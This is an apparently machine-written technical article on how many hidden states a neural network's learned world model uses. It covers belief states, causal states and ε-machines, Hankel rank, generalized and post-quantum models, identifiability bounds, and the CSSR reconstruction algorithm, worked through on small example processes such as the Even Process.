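# Discovering how many hidden states a learned world model uses

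## What it means for a network to use hidden states

A neural network that learns to predict sequences may build an internal model of the process that produces them. Often that process has hidden states, which never appear in the data, such as the board position behind a list of moves or a driver's location behind a list of turns. The network's model may then have states too, and researchers can ask how many there are and which lead to which. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. It arises because people design how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In the early 1990s, before the field had its name, researchers were already extracting finite automata (machines with a fixed list of states) from recurrent networks, which read a sequence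 one item at a time. Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what a predictor has to remember about the past, which physicists had begun to develop by then.

### Predicting the next token

A token is one item in a sequence, such as a word, part of a word, a letter, or a move in a game. In next-token prediction, a network receives the tokens so far and returns a probability for each token that could follow. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did follow. The network never receives a description of the process that produces the tokens, so any model of that process it learns must come from the tokens alone.

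The network computes long lists of numbers between its input and its output. The list at one layer and one position in the sequence is called an activation vector. Most large language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's activation vectors as a residual stream. The stream at each position starts as an encoding of the current token. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

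The stream's axes have no special meaning. If the whole space were rotated, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, the network would behave exactly as before. A state therefore need not correspond to any single number in the vector. It may be a direction, a region, or a position within a low-dimensional subspace.

### Hidden Markov models and beliefs

The simplest exact setting for questions about states is the hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM is always in one of a set of states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example called the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats the pattern "0, then 1,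 then a coin toss". It has three states, labelled A, B and C here.

| Current state | Emits 0 and moves to | Emits 1 and moves to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B (probability 1) | never |
| B | never | C (probability 1) |
| C | A (probability 1/2) | A (probability 1/2) |

For calculation, we collect these numbers into one matrix T(x) for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Adding the matrices for all the symbols gives the transition probabilities between states. Adding the entries in row i of T(x) gives the probability of emitting x in state i. Many textbooks use separate tables for transitions and emissions, which is a special case of this form.

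An observer who knows the matrices but sees only the symbols cannot in general know the state. The best such an observer can do is hold a belief state b, a row of probabilities, one for each state, given the symbols so far. When a symbol x arrives, the observer multiplies the belief by the matrix for x and then normalizes, so that the entries again sum to one:

b′ = b T(x) / (b T(x) 1)

The 1 at the end is a column of ones, and multiplying by it sums the entries. The divisor is also the probability the observer assigned to x before seeing it, so one calculation gives both the prediction and the new belief.

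Suppose the observer of the Zero-One-Random process starts with one third on each state, and a 1 arrives. B always emits a 1 and then moves to C, which puts 1/3 on C. C emits a 1 half the time and moves to A, which puts 1/6 on A. The total is 1/2, and dividing by it leaves 2/3 on C and 1/3 on A. If a second 1 follows, only C can have emitted it, and the process is now in A for certain. The same arithmetic fills in the other rows:

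| Symbols so far | Belief in A, B, C | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first row and the last two give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it. A network trained only to predict the next token still has a reason to distinguish such histories, because the probability of any longer continuation is a product of next-token probabilities, each taken after one more symbol. A predictor that gives the right next-token probabilities after every history therefore also gives the right probabilities for whole futures, as the physicist Paul Riechers explains in an interview with Filan, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*.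 The belief state holds everything about the past that those predictions require, so a good predictor has a reason to keep track of it.

This argument gives a reason to expect that a network represents the belief, but it doesn't prove it. It concerns the network's outputs and doesn't show where in the activations, if anywhere, the belief sits. A recurrent network has only its activation vector to carry the past forward, but a transformer can look back at earlier positions and recompute what it needs. A network might also predict well from just the last few tokens, an alternative that *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline. This shortcut would work perfectly in the Zero-One-Random process. Only six strings of three symbols ever occur, and each determines the state, so a network could memorize the right prediction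 for all six without containing anything that corresponds to A, B or C.

Low error is even weaker evidence when the predictions are only close to perfect. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given network tracks beliefs. Shai and colleagues found such beliefs in small transformers.

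### Causal states, unifilarity and the ε-machine

The six strings come in pairs. After 001 or 101 the process is in C, after 010 or 011 it is in A, and after 100 or 110 it is in B. A predictor loses nothing by treating the two members of a pair as one, since from that point on the same things happen with the same probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, make this into a definition. A causal state is a class of all histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. The definition mentions only symbols, so one can apply it without supposing any particular HMM behind them. (The word "causal" promises little here: Shalizi and Crutchfield mean it in the weakest sense they can, that one kind of event regularly follows another.)

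A model is unifilar if the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The Zero-One-Random model is unifilar even though state C emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, because the next state is A either way. Older papers, including Shalizi and Crutchfield's, call this property "deterministic", which is confusing in a model whose symbols are random.

The ε-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the labelled transitions between them. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that it is unifilar, that no equally good predictor of this kind uses less memory, and that it is the only one that uses so little. For the Zero-One-Random process, the ε-machine is the three-state model in the first table, but this is an easy case. Some other processes have far more causal states than generator states, which are the states of an HMM that could have produced the data.

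### What a count is good for

People often describe the search for such states as a search for a "world model", a term that, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes, lacks a precise definition. In reinforcement learning, it usually means a system that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. For counting states, the relevant meaning is narrower, namely an internal representation of the process that produces the data. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a usable test with two conditions. A simple function, such as a linear one, must map the activation vector to a simplified description of the process, and no equally simple function of the raw input may do the same. Without the second condition, the network could be credited with information that was already in the data. The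 paper does not accept accuracy as a substitute, since a lookup table can predict tic-tac-toe boards flawlessly.

A claim about a network's hidden states must also specify which process the model represents. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) construct an environment that has infinitely many causal states if an agent can take any actions. When the environment is coupled to a controller that regularly resets it, the resulting sequences have finitely many causal states. A network trained on those sequences could predict them with the finite model, and a researcher who expected the infinite one would wrongly conclude that the network had fallen short. For a network trained on next-token prediction, the starting point is the process that generates its training sequences.

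When the process is known, counting a network's hidden states lets one compare the network with the task it was supposed to learn. A network can split one true state into several or merge several into one, and Vafa and colleagues measured both errors in transformers they trained on routes through Manhattan. Each state of the true automaton is a pair of current intersection and destination, so the 4,580 intersections give about 21 million states. Nearly all of the networks' predicted turns were legal. Yet for about half of the states tested, the network trained on random walks allowed different continuations after two routes to the same state, so a count of its states would come out too high. The network trained on shortest paths made this error more often and also merged distinct states, finding only a fifth of the continuations that tell one state from another. When the researchers forced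 a random detour at one turn in ten, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%, while the random-walk network's share barely changed.

Networks can merge states systematically. In the board game Othello, two different positions may allow the same set of next moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave pretrained networks small new tasks that depended on the position, and found that the networks tended to treat such positions alike. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello all induced the layout of the board. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a network can hold information that it makes little use of. Yuan and Søgaard tested whether the board is present in what the models have learned, whereas Vafa, Chang and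 colleagues tested which distinctions a network relies on when it learns something new. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that tests for the presence of information can also mislead, because a probe, a small model trained to read some property off the activations, can reconstruct information that the network never learned as a distinct variable.

A network that splits one state in two and merges two others has the right number of states but the wrong model, so the transitions between states matter as much as the count.

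### The number is the unknown

Most methods for fitting a model with hidden states require the number of states at the outset. The Baum–Welch algorithm, the standard procedure for HMMs, starts from matrices of a chosen size and adjusts their entries to make the data more probable, but it never changes the size. Choosing the number of states requires a criterion other than fit, because a larger model can always match the fit of a smaller one. For example, suppose we replace state C of the Zero-One-Random process with two identical copies and have B move to each copy half the time. The new model has four states and generates the same strings with the same probabilities, and we can keep adding copies in this way indefinitely. On a finite sample, the larger model will usually fit slightly better because it also fits the noise.

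Much of the work on trained networks starts with the number of hidden states already known. Shai and colleagues generated data from an HMM they had chosen, calculated the belief state for every input, and fitted a linear map from the activations to those beliefs. The map's target has one entry for each generator state, so the number of states is fixed in advance. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) likewise specifies the process, computes the beliefs exactly and tests whether the network represents them, "rather than inferring an unknown world model from behavior". This is a sound way to test a theory of what networks represent, but it does not help someone who has a network and no HMM.

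Causal states seem to avoid this problem, since their definition leaves the number open. Shalizi and Crutchfield aim to infer a process's structure from the process itself, without prior assumptions, and they allow that it may have finitely many causal states, infinitely many, or a continuum. They also expect practical constraints to force approximations. The first is needed as soon as one has data instead of exact probabilities. Two histories from the same causal state will almost never show identical frequencies of what came next, so one must decide how large a difference to ignore. The number of states depends on this tolerance, ranging from one per history when it is too small to a single state when it is large enough. Activation vectors raise the same difficulty, because two histories that a network treats alike will seldom give exactly the same vector, and a distance between vectors,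 unlike a difference between probabilities, has no fixed meaning for prediction.

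## Deciding what to count

The number of states depends on what is counted as a state, even when the exact probability of every sequence is known and no tolerance is needed. One can count the hidden states of an HMM, the classes of histories a predictor must distinguish, or the coordinates of a linear model. For the second of the two small processes below, the correct counts are two, infinity and two, respectively.

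### The Even Process

The Even Process has two generator states, A and B. From A it emits 0 and stays, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B it always emits 1 and returns to A. Any run of ones between two zeros therefore has even length. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2010) uses it as an example of a finite ε-machine. The model is unifilar, and its two states have different distributions over future symbols because only A can emit a 0.

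The process moves from A to B on half of its steps from A and always returns to A on the next step, so in the long run it spends two thirds of its time in A. An observer therefore starts with probability 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. If the observer sees a 1, the 1/3 on B moves to A, and half of the 2/3 on A moves to B. Each state then has 1/3, which normalizes to 1/2. A second 1 restores the starting probabilities. After any 0, the observer knows the process is in A.

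| Symbols so far | Belief in A, B | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, or an even number of ones | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| an odd number of ones | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4 |
| last 0 followed by no ones or an even number | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| last 0 followed by an odd number of ones | 0, 1 | 1 |

The observer can hold four beliefs about two states, but the number of causal states depends on which histories are included. Finite histories fall into four classes, each with a different prediction. Infinitely long histories fall into two, because an endless run of ones has probability zero. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, call a causal state recurrent if the process keeps returning to it. They would call the other two classes here synchronization states, which represent histories too short to show which recurrent state the process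 is in. Their state-splitting algorithm removes synchronization states from its final result, so it would report two states.

That makes sense for one long series, because the chance of having seen no 0 halves with every two symbols and is 1 in 1,024 after 20. But networks often train on many short sequences. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) used sequences of eight tokens. In eight-symbol sequences from the Even Process, an observer would not yet have seen a 0 at 27% of positions on average. A network that predicted such sequences perfectly would have to distinguish all four cases, and a researcher who expected two states would mistake the other two for errors.

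The four beliefs also lie on a line, because the belief in A determines the belief in B. So for a perfect network, a method that counts clusters could return four and a method that counts dimensions could return one.

The number of beliefs can be infinite even when there are only two recurrent causal states. Travers and Crutchfield's Alternating Biased Coins process tosses two coins of different bias in turn. It has one recurrent causal state for each coin, but an observer can't be certain from any finite sequence which coin comes next, because either coin can produce either symbol. Suppose the first coin gives a 1 with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. After the symbols 1, 0, the odds are 9 to 1 that the first coin is next, and after 1, 0, 1, 0 they are 81 to 1. Each further repetition of 1, 0 multiplies the odds by 9, so the observer can hold infinitely many different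 beliefs.

### A two-state source with infinitely many causal states

The second process also has generator states A and B, but it is not unifilar. From A it always emits 1, then stays or moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and moves to A, each with probability 1/2. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) calls it the Simple Nonunifilar Source.

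A 0 shows that the process has just moved to A. Suppose n ones follow. The process may have stayed in A throughout, or moved to B at any one of the n steps and stayed there. That makes n + 1 possible paths, each with probability 1/2ⁿ, and only one of them ends in A. The belief in A is therefore 1/(n + 1). The chance that the next symbol is 0 is half the belief in B, or n/(2(n + 1)).

| Ones since the last 0 | Belief in A | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Share of time |
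|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 19% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/20 | 0.5% |

Each number of ones since the last 0 gives a different prediction, so each has its own causal state. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* adds that any unifilar model of this source needs infinitely many states. Synchronization states add nothing to this count, because an observer who has seen nothing assigns equal probability to A and B, as does one who has seen a 0 and then a 1.

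Most of these states hardly matter. The process spends more than 99% of its time in the first ten, and the predictions of the rest are all close together, just below 1/2. Five states are enough if we merge histories whose chances of a 0 differ by at most 0.05, and thirteen are enough with a tolerance of 0.01. Any finite count for this source therefore depends on the tolerance as much as on the process.

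Mess3, another process that Riechers and colleagues use, has no token that resets the observer's beliefs the way a 0 does here. It has three states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches the new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other two tokens with probability 0.075 each. Since no token rules out a state, the observer is never certain which state the process is in. The observer's beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle of all possible beliefs about the three states.

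### Measuring memory in bits

An infinite count need not mean infinite memory, because the process may visit most of the states very rarely. Statistical complexity takes this into account. If the process spends a share pᵢ of its time in recurrent causal state i, its statistical complexity is the entropy of those shares:

C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shalizi and colleagues describe this as the amount of information about the past that one must retain to predict. For the Even Process, whose two states have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, it is 0.92 bits. For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, the state with n ones has a share of (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺², and the infinite sum is about 2.71 bits, as *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) reports. The paper also warns against applying the formula to the two generator states, which would give only 1 bit.

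Both numbers are meaningful. A machine that generates the source only needs to remember whether it is in A or B, which takes 1 bit. A predictor cannot see that bit and has to remember how many ones have passed. A network trained on next-token prediction is in the predictor's position, so the generator's small number of states doesn't directly measure what the network has to track. When the causal states form a continuum in which no single state has positive probability, their entropy is infinite and is no longer a useful measure either.

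### Hankel rank and generalized HMMs

By another measure the two sources are equally simple. Imagine a table with a row for each history and a column for each future, and in each cell the probability of that history followed by that future. The table is infinite, but it may be possible to build every row as a weighted sum of a few of them. The smallest number of rows that suffices is the Hankel rank. A corner of the table for the Even Process looks like this:

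| History | no future | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no history | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The row for "1" is the first row minus the row for "0". The row for "0, 1" is half the first row minus the row for "0". Every other history's row is also a combination of the first row and the row for "0", even when the table includes longer futures, so the Hankel rank is 2. The rank is also 2 for the Simple Nonunifilar Source, because its infinitely many beliefs lie on a line, as the four beliefs do here.

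The rank never exceeds the number of states in an HMM for the process, but it can be smaller, because the weights in these sums may be negative while the probabilities in an HMM may not. A generalized HMM lifts that restriction. It keeps one matrix T(x) for each symbol, a starting row vector η and a fixed column vector **1**, and computes the probability of a sequence as before:

P(x₁ … x_L) = η T(x₁) … T(x_L) **1**

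The sum of the matrices must leave **1** unchanged, η**1** must equal one, and every sequence must have a nonnegative probability. The individual entries can otherwise be any real numbers. Each symbol still updates a state vector, but its entries are not always probabilities of being in particular hidden states.

This freedom makes the counting easier. A process has a finite generalized HMM exactly when its Hankel rank is finite (Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter, 2022, *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process*). The rank is the dimension of the smallest such model. Ordinary linear algebra is enough to find that model, and any two smallest models of the same process differ only by a change of coordinates. Nothing comparable is available for ordinary HMMs. The ε-machine is a standard form only for unifilar models, and *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes*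 (2011) notes that the search for a standard form for nonunifilar models has failed.

Mess3 shows why the generator states are hard to identify. Its matrices contain no zeros, so each update moves every point of the belief triangle strictly inside it. A slightly larger triangle would have the same property. Taking the larger triangle's corners as new states and rewriting the matrices to match gives a different HMM that still has three states and generates exactly the same sequences. The old and new beliefs differ only by a linear map, so a linear probe that recovers one set from a network's activations recovers the other just as well.

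### Three dimensions without a finite HMM

Sometimes even the number of generator states is infinite, although a small linear model exists. This cannot happen at Hankel rank 2, where the normalized states lie on a line and the permitted ones form a segment whose two ends can serve as the states of an HMM. At rank 3, the states lie in a plane, and the permitted region can have a curved edge.

The Moon process, which Fanizza and colleagues constructed and Riechers and colleagues named, has three symbols and a three-dimensional linear model. The symbol a resets the state. After that, and up to normalization, a single number t determines the state vector:

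(eᵗ, −1 − t, −1)

The reset sets t to 0. With the parameters Riechers and colleagues chose, each b adds 1 to t and each c subtracts ln 2. Because ln 2 is irrational, different numbers of b's and c's always give different values of t, and these values come arbitrarily close to every real number. The state vectors therefore fill in an exponential curve.

A finite HMM for this process would confine the beliefs to a polygon. Its beliefs are finite lists of probabilities, and the requirement that each probability be at least zero adds at most one straight side. The polygon would have to contain every point that the process can reach on the curve. Fanizza and colleagues prove that the curve is the edge of the region where all predictions are valid, so any point outside it would assign a negative probability to some future. A polygon inside that region could touch the curve only at its corners,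 so it would need infinitely many corners to contain all the reachable points.

The size of the smallest HMM can also depend on a parameter that does not affect the size of the linear model. Fanizza and colleagues discuss an older family of processes with a four-dimensional linear model, in which every b shrinks part of the state vector and rotates it by a fixed angle. If the angle is an irrational fraction of a circle, no finite HMM exists. If it is 1/101 of a circle, a finite HMM exists but needs at least 101 states. A tiny change in the angle, which would barely alter the statistics of short sequences, can therefore change the number of HMM states required from finite to infinite while the Hankel rank stays at 4.

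Researchers sort such processes by the kind of finite memory that could generate them. A classical process has a finite HMM. A quantum process can come from repeated measurements on a finite quantum system, whose permitted states may form a region with a curved boundary, such as a disc. A post-quantum process has a finite linear model but no finite quantum one. Fanizza and colleagues showed that the Moon process is post-quantum, because finitely many polynomial inequalities can describe any region that a finite quantum model allows but cannot describe an exponential curve. The Bloch Walk, an example from Riechers and colleagues, is quantum but not classical. A single qubit, the smallest quantum memory, can generate this process, which has a Hankel rank of 3.

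The physical names can mislead, because the data are ordinary sequences and an ordinary computer can store three real numbers to high precision. Riechers and colleagues found that networks trained on the Bloch Walk and the Moon process represent the three-dimensional states. Quantum dimension is another count, and it can be lower than the Hankel rank. For the Bloch Walk, the quantum dimension is 2 and the rank is 3. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) shows that a quantum memory of dimension d never needs more than d² linear dimensions.

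All these impossibility results concern exact models. The Bloch Walk has four possible tokens, so an HMM whose states record only the last three tokens has 64 states, and it approximates the process. Fanizza and colleagues leave open how many states an approximation of a given quality needs. Fitting an HMM to data from such a process will therefore give a finite number of states that depends on the sample and on the accuracy required.

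### Processes made of independent parts

Suppose two independent Even Processes run in parallel, and each pair of symbols becomes one of four tokens. The combined process has four states, AA, AB, BA and BB. A belief about four states normally takes three numbers, but here two are enough, because the probability of AA is the probability that the first process is in A times the probability that the second is, and the other three probabilities are products of the same kind.

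Separate beliefs about each part take fewer numbers than a joint belief, and the difference grows quickly with the number of parts. Five independent three-state processes have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief has 242 free numbers. Five separate beliefs have two free numbers each, or ten in all. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used these figures to predict what a network might learn. Their data came from three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. The Bloch Walk has no finite HMM, so in their case 243 is the dimension of the joint linear model, not a number of hidden states.

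The factored form loses nothing if, for each token, the joint matrix is a tensor product of one matrix for each part. Once the observer knows the token, it can then update its belief about each part without reference to the others. The parts may still influence one another through the symbols they emit. The condition fails, for example, when a channel sometimes replaces the whole token with a random one. The observer then doesn't know whether to trust the token, which is informative about either all five parts or none. This ties the beliefs about the parts together, so five separate beliefs no longer capture everything.

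The Hankel rank of 243 is the minimum size only for linear models, so it is consistent with finding ten dimensions. A model that stores the five beliefs separately has to multiply them to get the probability of a token, which is a nonlinear operation that a neural network can perform. A researcher who finds ten dimensions in the activations therefore cannot infer that the process has ten or eleven states, or that the network missed something because the joint model has far more dimensions.

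### When two models describe the same process

Many different models can generate the same process, so checking whether a recovered model matches a reference model requires comparing the probabilities they assign to sequences. Sequences of some finite length are enough. Comparing the number of states is inadequate, because the two HMMs for Mess3 have the same number of states but different matrices, and duplicating an HMM's states changes their number but not the output.

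Two HMMs with r and s states generate the same process if they give the same probability to every word (finite string of symbols) of up to r + s − 1 symbols. Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, credits this bound to Azaria Paz and gives a short proof. The proof joins the two HMMs into one linear model with r + s coordinates and reverses the sign of the second starting vector, so that the output for each word is the difference between its two probabilities. The vectors that the joint model can reach with words of length 0 span one dimension. Each time longer words are allowed, the span either gains at least one dimension or stays the same, and once it stays the same, it never grows again. It cannot have more than r + s dimensions, so it is complete by length r + s − 1. If the difference is zero for all words up to that length, it is zero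 for every vector in the span and hence for every longer word.

For two models with two states each, three symbols are enough. The probabilities of eight binary words would thus distinguish the Simple Nonunifilar Source from any other two-state HMM, in spite of its infinitely many causal states. But for large models the required length is forbidding, and Wieczyński proves a second bound that sometimes does much better. It applies to exact ε-machines, meaning finite ε-machines in which some finite word reveals the current state with certainty. Two such machines are identical, up to the names of their states, if they agree on the probabilities of all words of length

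a + b + d + 1

Each state of the first machine has a shortest word after which the machine must be in that state, and a is the length of the longest of these words. The second machine's b is defined the same way. Each pair of states within a machine has a shortest future to which the two states assign different probabilities, and d is the length of the longest such future in either machine. In the Even Process, the machine must be in state A after the word 0 and in state B after the word 0, 1, so a is 2. Only A can emit a 0, so a single symbol is enough to tell the two states apart and d is 1.

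The sum comes from two steps in the proof. A word of length at most a + b can reveal the states of both machines at once, so each state of the first machine can be matched to a state of the second. The remaining d + 1 symbols are then used to check that matched states have the same futures and the same successors.

For two machines with the Even Process's values, the formula gives 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is worse than the older bound of 3. The new bound is better for machines with many states that are easy to identify. Wieczyński considers binary processes whose state is the last m symbols, with a different probability of a 1 in each of the 2ᵐ states. Any word of m symbols reveals the state, and one further symbol separates any two states, so the new bound is 2m + 2, while the older one is 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1. At m = 10, when each machine has 1,024 states, the bounds are 22 and 2,047. A computer can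 list the roughly four million binary words of length 22, but no computer could list all those of length 2,047.

More specific knowledge can improve on both of these general formulas. Someone who already knows that the state is the last ten symbols needs only words of length 11. Wieczyński also cites a theorem that three consecutive symbols identify an HMM if one knows the number of states and the states' symbol distributions are linearly independent. A binary alphabet allows at most two linearly independent distributions, so in that case the theorem covers at most two states. Every such shortcut requires assuming something about the structure that a person counting states is usually trying to discover.

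The new bound does not cover the Alternating Biased Coins, where no finite word reveals the state and a is infinite. It assumes exact probabilities, so it gives no estimate of how much data or precision is needed. It also gives no procedure for recognizing the revealing words in a table of probabilities.

Riechers and Elliott offer a more general test for comparing models of different kinds. They convert each model, whether classical, quantum or post-quantum, into the smallest generalized HMM in standard coordinates. Two models generate the same process exactly when the converted models are identical. The smallest linear model is again the common reference, because every finite model can be converted into one.

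### Matching the count to the claim

For a claim about how a predictor groups histories, the relevant count is the number of causal states or beliefs, depending on whether the start of a sequence matters. For a claim about the dimension of activations, it is the Hankel rank minus one, to account for normalization, or the smaller factored dimension. Generator states suit a claim about how the data arose, but they are a poor target for a network trained only on the data, because several sets of generator states may fit that data equally well.

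| Count | Question it answers | Even Process | Simple Nonunifilar Source | When it is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator states of the smallest HMM | How few hidden states could produce the data? | 2 | 2 | When no finite HMM exists, as for the Bloch Walk and the Moon process |
| Recurrent causal states | How many classes of history must a predictor keep apart in the long run? | 2 | infinite | When no finite unifilar model exists |
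| Belief states | How many beliefs can an observer hold, counting from the first symbol? | 4 | infinite | When the recurrent causal states are infinite in number, or when no finite word reveals the state |
| Statistical complexity | How many bits about the past must a predictor retain? | 0.92 bits | 2.71 bits | When the causal states form a continuum with no single state of positive probability |
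| Hankel rank | How many dimensions does the smallest linear model have? | 2 | 2 | When no finite linear model exists |
| Factored dimension | How many numbers hold the beliefs if each independent part has its own? | 1 | 1 | When some part has infinite Hankel rank |

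## Splitting histories into causal states

The counts so far came from exact probabilities. Someone who has only a sequence of symbols must estimate those probabilities, and no sample is long enough to compare histories on every possible future. Procedures that recover causal states and their transitions from a sequence are called ε-machine reconstruction. Each examines histories of limited length and needs a rule for deciding when two estimated distributions count as equal.

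### Merging similar subtrees

James Crutchfield and Karl Young published the first such procedure in 1989. As Shalizi and colleagues describe it, the procedure slides a window of D symbols along the data and enters each string into a tree whose branches stand for symbols. Each branch counts how often the data followed it, and dividing that count by the total for all branches leaving the same node estimates the next symbol's probability. A node in the upper half of the tree represents a history, and the subtree below it holds the estimated probabilities of futures D/2 symbols long. If all the probabilities in two subtrees agree to within a tolerance δ, the procedure merges the two nodes, and it continues until no pair qualifies.

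No single value of δ suits both 20 observations and 20,000, because the standard error of an estimate near 1/2 is 0.11 in the first case and 0.0035 in the second. The result depends on the order of the mergers, because with δ at 0.05, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.54, and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58. Shalizi and colleagues also point out that the procedure can return nonunifilar states, which cannot be causal states, even when every symbol is independent of the rest.

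### Starting from one state

Shalizi and colleagues instead propose Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), which works in the opposite direction. It begins with a single state, as if the past had no bearing on the future, and adds states only when a statistical test rejects the ones it has. The user chooses L, the length of the longest history to examine, and the significance level α, the probability that the test will separate two samples from the same distribution.

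The algorithm groups histories by their last few symbols, here called endings:

1. Count every string of up to L + 1 symbols in the data. Put the empty ending, which all histories share, into one state, whose next-symbol distribution is the overall frequency of the symbols.
2. Extend each ending by one symbol into the past, so that 1 becomes 01 and 11. Test the next-symbol frequencies after the longer ending against those of the state that holds the shorter one. If they don't differ significantly, add the longer ending to that state. If they do, test it against the other states and put it in the closest one that the test accepts, or in a new state if the test accepts none. Update the states' distributions and repeat until the endings are L symbols long.
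3. Remove the transient states, to which the process does not keep returning.
4. For each state and each symbol, look up where the symbol leads from each ending in the state. If it leads to different states, split the state so that each part has a single successor. A split can spoil transitions elsewhere, so start the check again after each one. When every transition is unifilar, remove any new transient states.

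The fourth step always stops, because a state with only one ending cannot split further. Shalizi and Shalizi (2004) explain in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that the standard textbook methods for making an automaton's transitions unifilar do not work here, because those methods can combine histories with different next-symbol distributions, which undoes the second step.

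The test covers only the next symbol, whereas the definition of a causal state covers all futures. Testing one symbol ahead is enough if the model is unifilar, meaning that each symbol leads from the current state to a single next state. The probability of a longer future is a product of next-symbol probabilities, as it was for a network's predictions, so if every state gives the right next-symbol distribution, every factor in the product is right. Testing only the next symbol also takes much less data, since a binary source has two possible next symbols but 32 possible futures of length five.

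*Pattern Discovery in Time Series, Part II* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2002), an unfinished companion draft, gives a three-state process that needs the fourth step. Two of its states, X and Y, each emit a 1 half the time, so the second step groups their histories into one state. But a 1 leads from X to Y and from Y to the third state, where the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.8. The fourth step separates X from Y because the combined state has two successors on a 1.

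### The Even Process by hand

Shalizi and colleagues ran CSSR on 10,000 symbols from the Even Process, in which ones come in runs of even length, with L = 3 and α = 0.01. Their counts lead to the following decisions. The two states are labeled A and B from the start because they turn out to match the states of the process itself.

| Ending | Followed by a 1 | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
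| none | 6,687 of 9,996 | 0.669 | first state, P |
| 0 | 1,655 of 3,309 | 0.500 | new state, A |
| 1 | 5,032 of 6,687 | 0.753 | new state, Q |
| 00 | 818 of 1,654 | 0.495 | stays in A |
| 10 | 837 of 1,655 | 0.506 | stays in A |
| 01 | 1,655 of 1,655 | 1 | new state, B |
| 11 | 3,378 of 5,032 | 0.671 | moves to P |
| 000 | 422 of 836 | 0.505 | stays in A |
| 100 | 396 of 818 | 0.484 | stays in A |
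| 110 | 836 of 1,654 | 0.505 | stays in A |
| 001 | 818 of 818 | 1 | stays in B |
| 101 | 837 of 837 | 1 | stays in B |
| 011 | 841 of 1,655 | 0.508 | moves to A |
| 111 | 2,537 of 3,378 | 0.751 | moves to Q |

The four states correspond to the four beliefs that an observer of this process can hold. Only P and Q apply before the first 0.

The transitions are harder to find. From the ending 0, a 1 leads to 01, which is in B. From 01, a 1 leads to 011, which is in A. From 011, a 1 leads to 0111, but with L = 3 there are no four-symbol endings to look up. Keeping only the last three symbols turns 0111 into 111, an unbroken run of ones whose full length is unknown, and that ending is in Q. Most endings in A lead to B on a 1 while 011 leads to Q, so the algorithm wrongly splits A, and Q no longer counts as transient. There are now four recurrent states, one each for the endings 0, 01, 011 and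 111, and the last predicts a 1 with probability 0.751 however long the ones continue. A third of the positions in this sample follow three ones. A larger L makes the ambiguous run rarer but increases the number of states, because the rule always returns L + 1.

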